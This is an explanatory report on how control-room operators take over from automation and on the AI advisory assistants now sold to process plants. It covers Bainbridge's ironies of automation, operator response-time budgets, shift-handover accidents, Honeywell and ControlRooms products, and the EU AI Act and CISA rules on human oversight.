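In the hypothetical chemical plant, a controller holds the reactor at its target temperature by adjusting a cooling-water valve, which is normally 40% open. As the worn pump delivers less water, the controller opens the valve further. The temperature stays on target, so no alarm sounds. Once the valve is fully open, the controller can do nothing more, the temperature starts to climb, and the operator has to take over.

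A good handover starts when the system detects that it is close to its limit. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automatic control can camouflage a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. She wanted automatic systems to monitor their own variables for unusual movements and to fail obviously. If the valve controlling reactor temperature opens by 20 percentage points an hour, an alarm at 70% gives the operator an hour and a half before the valve is fully open, while an alarm on the temperature itself would sound only after that.

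The limits of a learned model are less obvious than those of a valve, because the model may give a confident answer in conditions unlike any in its training data. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposed AI agent for power grids that alerts the operator in advance when its confidence in its actions is low. This helps only if the agent's confidence falls before its performance does. That matters most in unfamiliar conditions, where developers have the least data to check it.

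The operator then has to notice the warning among all the other alarms on the console. At Toledo, seven minutes passed between a high-priority alarm and the radio call to the field. The warning also has to make clear that control is about to change. "Reactor temperature high" only describes a reading, so an operator may reasonably assume that the controller is still dealing with it.

Next, the system should pass on its finding and any actions it has already started. A useful message might read: "Cooling valve fully open. Reactor 2 degrees above target and rising by 0.5 a minute. Interlock stops the reactor in 12 minutes. Standby pump received a start command 40 seconds ago, no flow yet." Designers can easily leave out the last sentence. Without it, the operator may waste time trying to start the same pump, or shut the reactor down a minute before cooling would have returned.

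The operator also needs time to get oriented. According to Bainbridge, people who control a process by hand remember their predictions and decisions about it rather than raw readings, and they build up this picture gradually. Somebody who takes over suddenly lacks this picture and must act on very little information.

When control passes between the operator and the controller, both may act at once, or neither may act. In Wen's simulated separator, the controller closed a valve while the operator opened it, and the valve broke. The opposite error is harder to notice. Suppose the operator switches the cooling valve to manual and it stays fully open. When the standby pump starts, the reactor gets far more cooling than it needs, and the operator may still think the controller will close the valve. Bainbridge, citing research by Enstrom and Rouse, says a person must know which tasks the computer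 is handling and how. Otherwise, the same confusion arises as in a human team that hasn't agreed who does what.

Finally, both sides should confirm the transfer, preferably by checking its effect, because an "acknowledge" button isn't enough. For example, the operator can move the valve slightly while the screen shows "manual" beside it and see whether the flow responds. The same steps apply when the operator returns control to the machine, but the machine also needs data on what changed. If a field operator has closed a hand valve that has no sensor, the controller will resume with incorrect information about the plant.

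### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about the process industries. Her central irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection that includes the hardest ones, and operators often get little support for them.

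Physical skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a controller may have become a beginner again at manual control. A practised operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and sets the process swinging. An out-of-practice operator who sees a reactor's temperature swing after taking over can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was too large. Manual takeover usually happens when something has already gone wrong, so it calls for more skill than usual.

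Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could substitute for practice with feedback. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. More than forty years later, most of those operators must have retired.

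Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore need an alarm system to detect problems, and someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Some plants make operators log readings to keep their attention on the process, but she points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Checking a computer's decisions is even harder. If the computer is used because it weighs more factors faster than a person can, the operator cannot check its work in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

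*The ironies of human factors* (2025) returns to these points and adds that human variability is an asset, and that few common human-factors solutions would work without it. In the cooling fault, for example, an operator might depart from the usual sequence because the standby pump sounded rough on the previous day's round.

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast the process moves and how much a shutdown costs:

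| Situation | Her suggestion |
|---|---|
| Shutdown is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically |
| The process can be left for several minutes | Let the operator work out what is happening, then shut down by hand |
| Failure develops within seconds | Respond automatically, and don't build the process if no reliable response exists and failure would be unacceptable |
| Failure is less fast, but there is little time to think | Buy time with responses the operator has practised often on a realistic simulator |

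To maintain skills, she suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that idea seemed laughable. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so for extreme situations she wanted training in general strategies rather than specific responses. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

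She applied the same reasoning to advice, arguing that an operator who follows a computer's recommendation reacts more slowly and less smoothly than one who works out the sequence alone, and gets no practice in working it out. The formaldehyde experiment contradicts her claim about speed, at least for people who had never run the plant and were dealing with faults the software covered. It was far too short to test her claim about practice, which still stands.

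### What happened when the automation failed

Researchers later tested whether people cope worse when a more capable system fails. They call the idea the lumberjack effect, because the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. "DOA" is the degree of automation, which is higher if a machine does more of the work at one of the four stages of a task or also takes over later stages.

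With more automation, people performed better and had a lower workload as long as the system worked. When it failed, their performance suffered more and they had poorer situation awareness.

The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each study by degree of automation and by result, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if every step up in automation improves the result and −1 if every step makes it worse. For performance, the average was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when people had to do the task by hand after a breakdown. Only nine of the studies measured performance after a breakdown, and five of them found that more automation made it worse.

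The effect looked strongest in comparisons of software that analyses information with software that also chooses the action. In the six studies that compared the two, the averages were 0.68 with working automation and −0.90 after a breakdown. Designers often treat the step between the two as a boundary, which makes sense because people who choose their own actions have to keep thinking about the process. But the −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six studies, which is weak evidence for a design rule. The formaldehyde results are also consistent with the boundary, because people who had followed a recommendation were worse at predicting what their action would do.

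Most of the 18 studies used students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) therefore tested the lumberjack model with expert operators performing realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator. Crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure-relief system, either by hand or with a computerised system at one of three degrees of automation, and the researchers looked at how they handled a valve that failed to close. Performance did not decline with more automation, and the researchers' measure of situation awareness improved. They concluded that the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex systems.

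Wickens and colleagues' most important objection is that the valve failed while the support system kept working. A true test would have removed the support system or made it give wrong instructions. They add that eight crews per condition may have been too few to detect a difference, and that the study didn't measure routine performance. The awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings mattered in a given situation, but an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Operators also reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

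The objection about which system failed is convincing, but it also makes the study more useful. The simulator study gives some reassurance about cases where the plant breaks and the software helps. Operators also face cases where the software itself is wrong or missing, and the best evidence on those still comes mostly from students. Jamieson and Skraaning argued earlier that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from one may not carry over to the other. Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect's relevance to real workplaces is an open question.

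Balfe's *Impact of Automation* also favours automation in a complex control environment. Perceived workload fell as automation increased, during both disruptions and normal running, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. But a disruption that the automation can handle doesn't require operators to take over, so these results don't show how participants would have managed if the automation had stopped.

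### How much time the operator has

Whether a takeover succeeds often depends on simple arithmetic:

spare time = warning time − (time to notice + time to understand + time to act)

The time to act has to include the plant's own delay, such as the two minutes that the backup nitrogen supply needed to start in the formaldehyde plant. With invented but plausible figures for the failing cooling pump, the budget looks like this:

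| | Quiet shift | Alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the warning | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| Understand the situation | 4 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Act, and wait for the plant to respond | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Total | 7 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Spare time with a 10-minute warning | 3 minutes | 2 minutes too late |
| Spare time with a 5-minute warning | 2 minutes too late | 7 minutes too late |

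Some products, which the next section covers, warn operators about 5 to 10 minutes ahead. Whether that is enough depends on the total time operators need to respond, which few people have measured in plants. Johnsen and Park, of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, write in their abstract that they observe it can take 10 minutes to notice, understand and act correctly in a crisis. The figure is EEMUA 191's planning allowance for each alarm, which is sensible, but they did not obtain it by timing operators in emergencies.

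Johnsen and Park give a range of 2 to 10 minutes for handling an unexpected situation. They base the lower limit on the US Airways flight that ditched in the Hudson River after hitting birds and losing all engine power. The pilots were highly experienced and had an excellent cockpit layout, but still took two minutes to decide what to do, which Johnsen and Park regard as an exceptional minimum. They also note that radar systems for avoiding collisions at sea take one to three minutes to identify a problem, and conclude that nobody should expect an operator to be faster in a less structured setting.

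In the formaldehyde experiment, participants working without recommendations took on average about six minutes from the start of the fault to their last adjustment in each of the two tank scenarios, and about thirteen minutes in the scenario with an alarm flood. These times fit the ten-minute allowance fairly well, but the participants knew that something was about to go wrong, unlike operators on a night shift.

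Plants also need to design warning times for their slower responses, which probably come from the busiest shifts, rather than for the average. Suppose operators' response times are normally distributed, with a mean of 7 minutes and a standard deviation of 2 minutes. A 7-minute warning is then too short half the time, and a 10-minute warning is still too short about one time in 15.

Engineers can warn operators earlier, but predictions made further ahead are usually less certain, so operators will get more false alarms. They can also use a better display to shorten the operator's part of the work, or slow the plant down. In the formaldehyde plant, slowing the methanol pump delayed the fall in pressure, and a controller could take a holding action like that automatically while the operator works out what is wrong. A holding action can be useful even if the diagnosis is incomplete, but engineers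 still need to check it for each process, since slowing one flow can upset another.

### Who should have the final say

In industrial plants, interlocks already stop overheating reactors without an operator's approval, and few people would want to change that. People disagree about whether software that chooses actions from data should also be allowed to take steps short of a shutdown without approval, such as adjusting valves to recover from an upset.

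Abbas and colleagues propose giving the software a larger role when operators are struggling. During an upset, the hidden Markov model they used to predict failed responses would estimate whether the operator will cope. If not, the system could request approval to handle part of the recovery. It could also check the operator's actions against an expert standard or alert a supervisor. The researchers suggest using the system to train junior operators and to help experienced ones when too many alarms arrive at once.

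The third scenario supports handing control to the system, since a controller could easily have followed the changing temperature recommendations that people struggled to enter by hand.

The reported accuracy of 95.8% doesn't establish that the predictions are good enough, because many of the system's requests to take over would be unnecessary even if the figure held for new operators. Suppose operators are heading for failure in 50 of 1,000 upsets, and the model is right 95.8% of the time both in those upsets and in the rest. The system would make about 48 correct requests and 40 needless ones. Nearly half of the requests would therefore interrupt an operator who was about to succeed, during an upset, when interruptions are especially harmful.

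Asking for approval is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the system would ask when it predicts that the operator can't cope, and then rely on that same operator to judge the request. An overloaded operator may click "yes" just to dismiss the prompt. Others may refuse. Bainbridge quotes Sinaiko's observation that people let the computer carry most of the responsibility when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. A supervisor could approve the request instead, but would also need time to understand the situation.

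Johnsen and Park argue for meaningful human control, which they define as people's ability to control a system, including its technology and organisation, well enough to avoid accidents, given human abilities and limits. They prefer this idea to "human oversight", the term in the EU's AI Act, because meaningful control requires companies to design equipment, staffing and work processes so that people stay in control. A person at a screen who may press "stop" provides oversight, but lacks meaningful control if the warning comes too late or the display makes no sense. Johnsen and Park draw on literature, expert interviews and accident cases, and do not test whether plants that follow their advice have fewer accidents.

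The principle gives a practical test for the takeover proposal. Johnsen and Park say nobody should blame operators who had less than 3 to 10 minutes to understand a new situation. If the software asks for approval with 90 seconds left, the operator's consent means very little. Either the request has to come several minutes before the deadline, or the company should decide in advance to let the machine act and should take responsibility for that decision.

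Leyli-abadi and colleagues, whose framework covers power grids, railways and air traffic, describe three ways to divide the work:

| Arrangement | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Full human control with AI assistance | Gathers and combines information, and may suggest decisions | Carries out every action |
| Joint decision-making | Observes, decides and acts alongside the person | Does the same, while each keeps the other informed |
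| Full AI control | Runs simple, self-contained functions | Directs those functions, and intervenes in detail if the system fails |

They say no single arrangement suits every situation. In the last arrangement, the system must be able to fall back to lower levels of automation after a fault, which brings back all the problems Bainbridge described. People who normally never handle the details must then intervene "with the finest granularity of control".

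Leyli-abadi and colleagues give a cautious example from practice. GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a grid control room, offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. Operators choose the plan and carry it out. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want the tool shown to be reliable, robust and explainable before anyone considers the other arrangements. It still needs measures of its own uncertainty. Success on the grid would not show that the same arrangement works in an upset, because comparing plans over hours is much easier than saving a reactor in ten minutes.

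The Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa used a program trained by reinforcement learning to control a distillation column in a chemical plant for weeks. A long, steady run is evidence that such software can control a process, but it provides much less evidence about how well operators would take over after weeks of watching the software succeed.

Bainbridge's division of decisions by speed seems the best starting point for plants. If an event develops within seconds, the machine has to act, and the company should choose that action in advance. If the operator has an hour, there is little reason to take the decision away. The hard cases develop over about 2 to 15 minutes. In these, an automatic holding action is easier to defend than a full takeover because it gives the operator more time and commits the plant to less.

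### Passing open problems to the next shift

Bainbridge writes that operators who ran a process by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who arrives on the hour and signs the log does not get this preparation.

At BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, a night shift partly filled a distillation tower and then stopped. The log contained almost nothing about how full the tower was or which steps remained. The day shift resumed filling it with the outlet closed. The level instrument covered only the bottom of the tower and showed a slowly falling level while liquid rose to the top. A separate high-level alarm did not sound. The tower overflowed and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people according to Johnsen and Park.

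Five years later, an Enbridge oil pipeline broke near Marshall, Michigan, during a planned shutdown. The control room received alarms, but staff attributed them to a gap of vapour in the oil, which can form when pumping stops. The next shift adopted that explanation and restarted the pumps twice. The spill continued until somebody outside the company reported oil.

At Texas City the day shift received too little information at handover, and a longer log would have helped. At Marshall the incoming shift received the vapour explanation, which sounded complete, without enough of the evidence that could have overturned it, so a longer log that repeated the explanation would not have helped.

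Timing adds to the danger. Johnsen and Park point out that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Bhopal and Chernobyl all happened between midnight and five in the morning, when people are less alert. They recommend removing or reducing safety-critical work at night and during changes of responsibility. A plant can delay planned work, such as switching to a standby pump, until the new shift has settled in, but operators must respond to a leak whenever it happens.

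Slow faults are easily forgotten because they last through so many handovers. Suppose each shift has a 98% chance of correctly telling the next one about the worn bearing, and nothing else brings it up again. After forty handovers, the chance that the current operator knows about it is only 45%. If a written record stays open until somebody closes it, later operators can still learn about the bearing even when one tired operator forgets to mention it.

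### What a handover record must hold

For the cooling pump, a useful record could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding, and how certain it is | Bearing in pump A probably worn. Not confirmed |
| Evidence for and against | Vibration doubled in three weeks. Fitter moved the sensor on Tuesday |
| Risk and deadline | Seizure possible in 5 to 12 days. Cooling lost if pump B is unavailable |
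| Work done | Field operator listened at 14:00 and heard no grinding |
| Work pending, and who has it | Workshop to return pump B by Thursday |
| Changes to normal protection | Vibration alarm shelved until 20:00. Cooling valve in manual at 60% |
| What would change the plan | Switch or shut down if vibration passes 7 millimetres per second |

The line on evidence against the finding might have helped at Marshall. It lets the next operator reopen the question without contradicting a colleague who has gone home. The line on changed protection matters because an alarm can remain shelved after the operator who shelved it has left. At Toledo, operators could shelve some alarms for up to twelve hours, a whole shift.

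Software can fill in part of this record reliably. The control system can list which alarms are shelved and which controllers are in manual without relying on anybody's memory. It has no record that the field operator heard no grinding or that the fitter moved the sensor unless somebody enters it. A summary written by a language model may also turn "probably worn" into "worn", and after three shifts nobody will remember that the finding was only a suspicion. Each statement in the summary should therefore link to the reading or log entry behind it.

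There is little evidence on whether machine-written summaries help. The power-station operators in the EXPLAIN project never evaluated the written summaries on their dashboard, and no published experiment appears to have compared plant shifts that receive such summaries with those that receive ordinary logs. Researchers could make this comparison in a simulator by planting several open problems, including a wrong diagnosis, and measuring how many the incoming operator finds and how long it takes.

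The operator's memory should also be tested. Bainbridge cites research showing that people remember information better when they have had to work out what it means, and she wondered how much operators would learn from displays so good that nobody had to think about them. Operators could likewise remember little of a perfect summary. A plant can guard against this with little extra work by having the incoming operator read the record, look at the live screens, and then tell the outgoing operator what is wrong, what might happen next and what would change the plan. If their accounts differ, the outgoing operator is still there to resolve the difference.

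## Assistants now sold to plants, and the rules they must meet

Plants can now buy assistants from several suppliers that warn of upsets, suggest what to do and write shift summaries. A language model in each product writes its answers in ordinary sentences. These are easier to read than a fault score, but they can make it harder to see how weak the evidence is.

### How an assistant produces a message

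In a typical design, a predictor separate from the language model detects signs of the worn bearing in the cooling-water pump. It compares live vibration and temperature readings with past data and flags a deviation, such as vibration 40% higher than normal for the pump's speed.

The assistant then looks for documents relevant to the finding. Software has already converted each passage in the plant's manuals, procedures and logbooks into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. The assistant converts the finding in the same way and retrieves the passages with the closest lists. It may also look up live data, such as whether the standby pump is available.

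Finally, the assistant passes the finding, the data and the passages to the language model, which writes the advice a word or a few letters at a time, choosing what is likely to come next based on its training. Engineers call this use of retrieved passages retrieval-augmented generation. In *When Interfaces Adapt*, a master's thesis from the University of Gothenburg, Öberg (2026) cites research suggesting that the method makes answers more reliable in safety-critical work because they draw on validated documents.

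A supplier can also have the model write guidance in advance. Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) describes a Honeywell product in which a small language model reads a plant's written procedures and turns them into work instructions. If there is no written procedure, the model interviews an engineer. Colin Hams of Honeywell said that the plant's experts verify every situation before operators can use the guidance, because AI can hallucinate, or make things up. This gives the experts time to find mistakes, but it covers only situations that somebody has prepared for. Rasmussen and Goodstein made the same objection to stored answers in 1985. The experts also can't check in advance whether the software will recognise the right situation when it occurs.

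### Where the advice can be wrong

Suppose the assistant writes: "The bearing in pump A is failing because of poor lubrication. Switch to pump B within 48 hours, following procedure 14." This short message could be wrong in at least four ways:

| Error | Example | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong finding | The vibration rose because a fitter moved the sensor | Ask the fitter, or send somebody to listen to the pump |
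| Wrong retrieval | Procedure 14 describes a pump that the plant replaced last spring | Compare the equipment number and revision date with the pump now installed |
| Invented cause | No reading or log entry mentions lubrication | Ask for the source, then read it |
| Unwarranted confidence | Only half of such warnings turn out to be real, but the message says "is failing" | Look at the predictor's probability and its past record |

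These errors add up. If the finding is right 80% of the time, the retrieval 90% and the writing 95%, and the errors are independent, all three are right only 68% of the time.

The invented cause is probably the hardest to notice, because poor lubrication is a common cause of bearing wear. A link to a source helps only if the operator opens it, since the passage may say something else. The designer can make checking easier by showing the relevant sentence from the procedure next to the advice.

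A message's tone is a poor guide to its reliability. A language model can write that equipment "is failing" whether the predictor's probability was 50% or 95%. Designers can show operators the difference by having ordinary software insert the probability as a number that the model can't reword.

Asking the assistant the same question again is also a weak check. CISA notes that engineers usually build randomness into language models, so the answer can change. Conflicting answers are a good reason for doubt, but the assistant may also repeat the same wrong passage both times.

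### Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant

Honeywell first described a pilot of its assistant at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. Honeywell (2025) said that, in preliminary results, the assistant successfully forecast five potential events in the delayed coking unit, which turns heavy residue into lighter products and solid coke. The warnings came an average of 12 minutes before an alarm incident.

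The commercial launch followed on 19 March 2026. Honeywell (2026) said that in pilots with partners including Chevron and TotalEnergies, the assistant predicted alarm incidents an average of 5 to 10 minutes before they would have happened, and that this let operators correct problems quickly. Under the time budget in the handover section, a 5-minute warning would be too short even on a quiet shift.

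Some warnings can also be much shorter than the average. Four warnings of 14 minutes and one of 4 minutes average 12 minutes, but the operator who gets the 4-minute warning may not have time to act on it.

Neither release gives a false-warning rate, the number of missed events or any measurement of how operators performed, so the five forecasts at Port Arthur are hard to interpret. Five correct warnings out of six would be an excellent result, but five out of 100 would mean operators had to deal with 95 false ones. Even if the unit had only five events and the assistant forecast all of them, its long-run detection rate could be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence.

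When an operator acts on a warning and no alarm sounds, it is also hard to know whether the warning was right. A plant can test the assistant's accuracy by hiding its warnings from operators for several months, then comparing them with the alarms that followed. This trial would measure false warnings and missed events, but the plant would need a second trial to test how operators respond to the warnings.

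The assistant is now part of a larger product, Experion Cognition. SME Channels' *Honeywell Unveils AI-Powered Experion Cognition* gives its planned release as the third quarter of 2026. In Control Global's report, Honeywell says its pilots brought better response times and more consistent alarm handling at Chevron, and produced alerts that avoided delayed-coker trips at TotalEnergies. ADNOC Gas tested tools for detecting faulty sensors and process anomalies, which Honeywell says showed potential to reduce unplanned downtime. The Control Global article gives no figures for any of these results.

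Experion Cognition can also act without an operator. If a sensor drifts, the software can replace its reading with a calculated value. This could keep a controller from reacting to a bad reading, but the calculation can also be wrong. In the leaking-tank example, software that relied on the flow meters could replace the correct, steady level reading with a rising one and hide the leak. Operators would need to see that the value is an estimate, with the original reading beside it.

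### ControlRooms' troubleshooting agents

ControlRooms, a company in Austin, Texas, launched a competing product on 2 September 2026. Its press release, which Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* reproduces, describes four AI agents, which are programs that each carry out part of a task:

- Detect looks for unusual combinations of readings across thousands of instruments before ordinary alarms sound.
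- Advise uses engineering knowledge, plant documents and procedures to suggest solutions.
- Log records operators' observations as text or hands-free voice notes.
- Handover drafts a written summary and an audio recap for the next shift.

Log could improve handover records, because a voice note makes it easy to add what a field operator heard at the pump. But ControlRooms also says that every alert, note and resolution makes its agents smarter, which could spread mistakes. Suppose an operator records that a harmless gap of vapour caused a pressure drop, when the real cause is a leak. At Marshall in 2010, one shift passed that kind of explanation to another without any software. If ControlRooms' agents learn from the operator's note, they may offer the same explanation next time, and the next operator will see it as support from past experience.

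An operator can listen to the handover agent's audio recap while walking to the console, but would need links in the written summary to check it.

ControlRooms says that its software is live at more than 30 plants and is adding tens of millions of dollars to its customers' profits. It says that one customer projected an extra $25 million in earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation by 2030, but the projection doesn't show how much of the money would come from better decisions by operators. The company also says the software cuts through false positives, but its release includes no error rates or results from users.

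The two 2026 user studies described earlier, with operators at a Swedish paper mill and on a car manufacturer's press line, tested other interfaces, so they don't provide the missing evidence for either company's product.

### Yggdrasil and operators far from the equipment

Aker BP plans to have operators in an onshore control room in Stavanger run the three platforms at Yggdrasil, an oil and gas development more than 150 kilometres off the Norwegian coast. Two platforms will normally have nobody on board, and the company hopes to leave the third unmanned for periods too. Production should start in 2027.

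Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy, which supplies the platforms' control systems, described the project in the trade magazine POWER. He says the companies are developing systems to give operators anomaly alerts, prioritised lists of actions, and shift plans that account for equipment status and safety limits. The eventual goal is to start the facilities with one button. These are a supplier's plans, and there are no results yet.

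Distance changes the value of a warning because it makes checking expensive. In the earlier pump example, a check cost $500, and checking first was by far the cheapest choice. If a check requires a $30,000 helicopter trip and intervening still costs $20,000, the operator should intervene at once, even though the warning is probably false. A camera or inspection robot could make checking cheap again, but only for faults it can detect. Koch says Siemens Energy already uses drones and robots with cameras and thermal imaging at other sites.

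### Screens that rearrange themselves

Experion Cognition includes what Honeywell calls a generative interface, which Hams says follows the plant's existing rules for screen layout. A generated screen might enlarge the cooling loop when the pump's vibration rises and shrink the stable parts of the plant. This could save the operator a search, or it could move a reading the operator was about to look at. Öberg studied how far screens should adapt in this way, in a thesis with ABB's research centre.

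A pulp and paper operator told Öberg that operators learn where everything is, and that moving things would slow their search for errors. An operator leader compared this to somebody moving the folders on a computer desktop. Both were more positive about help solving problems. The operator liked the idea of an alarm screen that stays in one place but shows suggested actions, relevant trends and what worked last time.

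The operator had also worked with an AI monitoring system that was mostly reliable but could freeze when values diverged widely, and someone then had to step in. An AI specialist warned that adaptation adds another thing to track when reaction times are short.

Öberg turned the interviews and a literature review into six design principles, which favour limited, predictable changes over a fully dynamic screen. Little of the evidence comes from operators. The abstract refers to interviews with eight operators, but the participant list contains one operator and one operator leader; the rest are designers, managers and technical specialists. Six designers then tried three of the principles by sketching screens for ten minutes. No operator used a working prototype, and Öberg recommends this as the next step.

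### Human readiness levels

Engineers often describe a product's maturity by its technology readiness level, from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for a system ready for field use. Software that works reliably but confuses operators can still score high on this scale. A second scale, the human readiness level, addresses this problem. According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2022), the American National Standards Institute approved it in September 2021 as ANSI/HFES 400-2021.

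The new scale also has nine levels, and Steelman and Handley (2021), in *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)*, describe it as a way to evaluate whether a technology is ready for safe and effective human use. The two scales run in parallel. At level 4, for example, engineers test components in a laboratory while human-factors specialists model users' work, test parts of a task and compare designs, according to Sandia National Laboratories. Here is roughly how the scales could apply to the pump assistant:

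| Level | Technology evidence | Human evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The idea is sound, and the predictor finds worn bearings in old data | Studies of operators' work show what they need to know before switching pumps |
| 4 | The predictor and the language model each work in a laboratory | Operators read sample messages, and designers compare what they understood |
| 5–6 | A prototype works with realistic plant data | Operators use it in a simulator, with right and wrong advice |
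| 7–8 | The complete system works in a plant | Operators use the complete system on shift, and researchers count their errors and response times |
| 9 | The system keeps working in routine use | Operators use it successfully in all conditions, and the company keeps measuring their performance |

The standard in the last row is demanding. *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale* defines level 9 as successful use "across the operational envelope with systematic monitoring of human system performance". For the pump assistant, that envelope includes start-ups, night shifts and alarm floods.

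Honeywell and ControlRooms have software running in real plants, which suggests a high technology readiness level. Their releases report warning times, plant numbers and money, but not operators' performance, so an outsider can't tell which human readiness level either product has reached. A buyer could ask for the evidence in the right-hand column.

Handley (2025), in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)*, points out that the standard defines the levels but no process for producing the data behind them. Two suppliers could therefore claim the same level after very different tests. There is also little experience with the scale in the process industries. *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to ensure safety in automation* applied it to remote operation of oil and gas production facilities and reports finding no earlier description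 of such a case in that industry.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts most of its duties on high-risk systems. An industrial system can be high-risk in two main ways. It can be a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It can also be a safety component of a product, such as pressure equipment, that already needs an independent assessment under EU safety law.

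An assistant that protects equipment at a power station could therefore be high-risk, while the same software at a formaldehyde plant might not be, even though a mistake there could be just as dangerous. It is also unclear when advice counts as a safety component. The pump assistant is harder to classify than software that shuts down a reactor, which clearly has a safety function, or software that plans routine painting, which doesn't. The operator makes the decision but may rely on the assistant's warning.

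A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and the Act's other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission, providers have had to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with an AI. The duty covers chatbots and AI agents, whether or not they are high-risk. A provider must therefore make sure an operator knows that advice about a pump came from an AI, but this duty doesn't require the provider to say how often such advice is right.

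For high-risk systems, Article 13 covers the information that the supplier gives the "deployer", here the company that runs the plant. According to RGPD's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*, the system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must also come with concise, complete, correct and clear instructions that state the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and known circumstances that could create risks.

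This could produce some of the figures missing from the suppliers' press releases. But if a supplier reports only a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, the company still has to work out what share of the alarms will be true at its own plant. The instructions may also end up in an engineer's office, since Article 13 doesn't require the figures to appear on the operator's screen.

Article 14 gets closer to the operator. It requires a design that people can effectively oversee, and the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

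| What the person must be able to do | Example for the pump assistant | What Article 14 leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Know that nobody has tested it with the thicker product | Which limits the screen must show |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Practise with wrong advice in a simulator | Whether awareness changes what people do |
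| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether 0.87 is a probability | Whether to use numbers, words or colours |
| Decide not to use it, or override it | Keep pump A running | How long the operator has to decide |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Switch off the assistant and keep normal pump controls | What a safe state is for software that only advises |

The missing time limit is the most serious gap for a control room, because an override button and a clear explanation are of little use to an operator who has no time to read and decide.

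The Act's requirement on awareness of automation bias is also weak. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the requirement will be hard to enforce and that the Act, by focusing on providers, does too little about design and context as causes of the bias. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, which gives operators a chance to object to rules that encourage the bias, such as having to justify in writing every recommendation they reject.

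### The CISA principles

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is voluntary but more specific about plants. It asks companies to understand AI, decide whether they need it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. It also says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology.

That rule is clear for a model that shuts a valve by itself, but less clear for one that advises an operator to keep a reactor running. If the operator has two minutes and can't check the advice, the model has in effect made much of the decision.

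CISA's advice on errors would give operators the most useful information. CISA says companies should know when the system is likely to fail and how its false positives compare with the base rate of real faults. That comparison gives the share of warnings that are true. In an example about predictive maintenance, CISA recommends dashboards that track the AI's performance, ideally on the screens operators already use.

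CISA advises companies to negotiate contracts that give explicit details of a product's AI features, and to have suppliers disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice. Plant owners should be able to specify when to turn particular AI features off.

CISA wants plants to limit AI's active control when no person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes the control logic, CISA recommends points at which a person can intervene. Honeywell's automatic replacement of sensor readings would be a good place for one. Plants should also set thresholds for returning to ordinary automation or manual control when the AI's performance falls too low.

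The guidance leaves those thresholds to each company. It also says it is an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for operational technology, and that international technical standards for AI mostly cover office computing.

### Norway and ISO 11064

According to Johnsen and Park, Norway's petroleum regulations mandate ISO 11064, an international standard for designing control centres around the people who work in them. The rule is not about AI, but its aim of giving operators the information their tasks require applies whether that information comes from a pressure gauge or a language model.

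Johnsen and Park say that human factors are often an afterthought in oil and gas. They cite a 2015 HSE study, which found that regulation had a permanent effect on companies' willingness to consider human factors. That finding is a good argument for a mandatory standard over voluntary guidance, but it doesn't show that ISO 11064 by itself prevents accidents.

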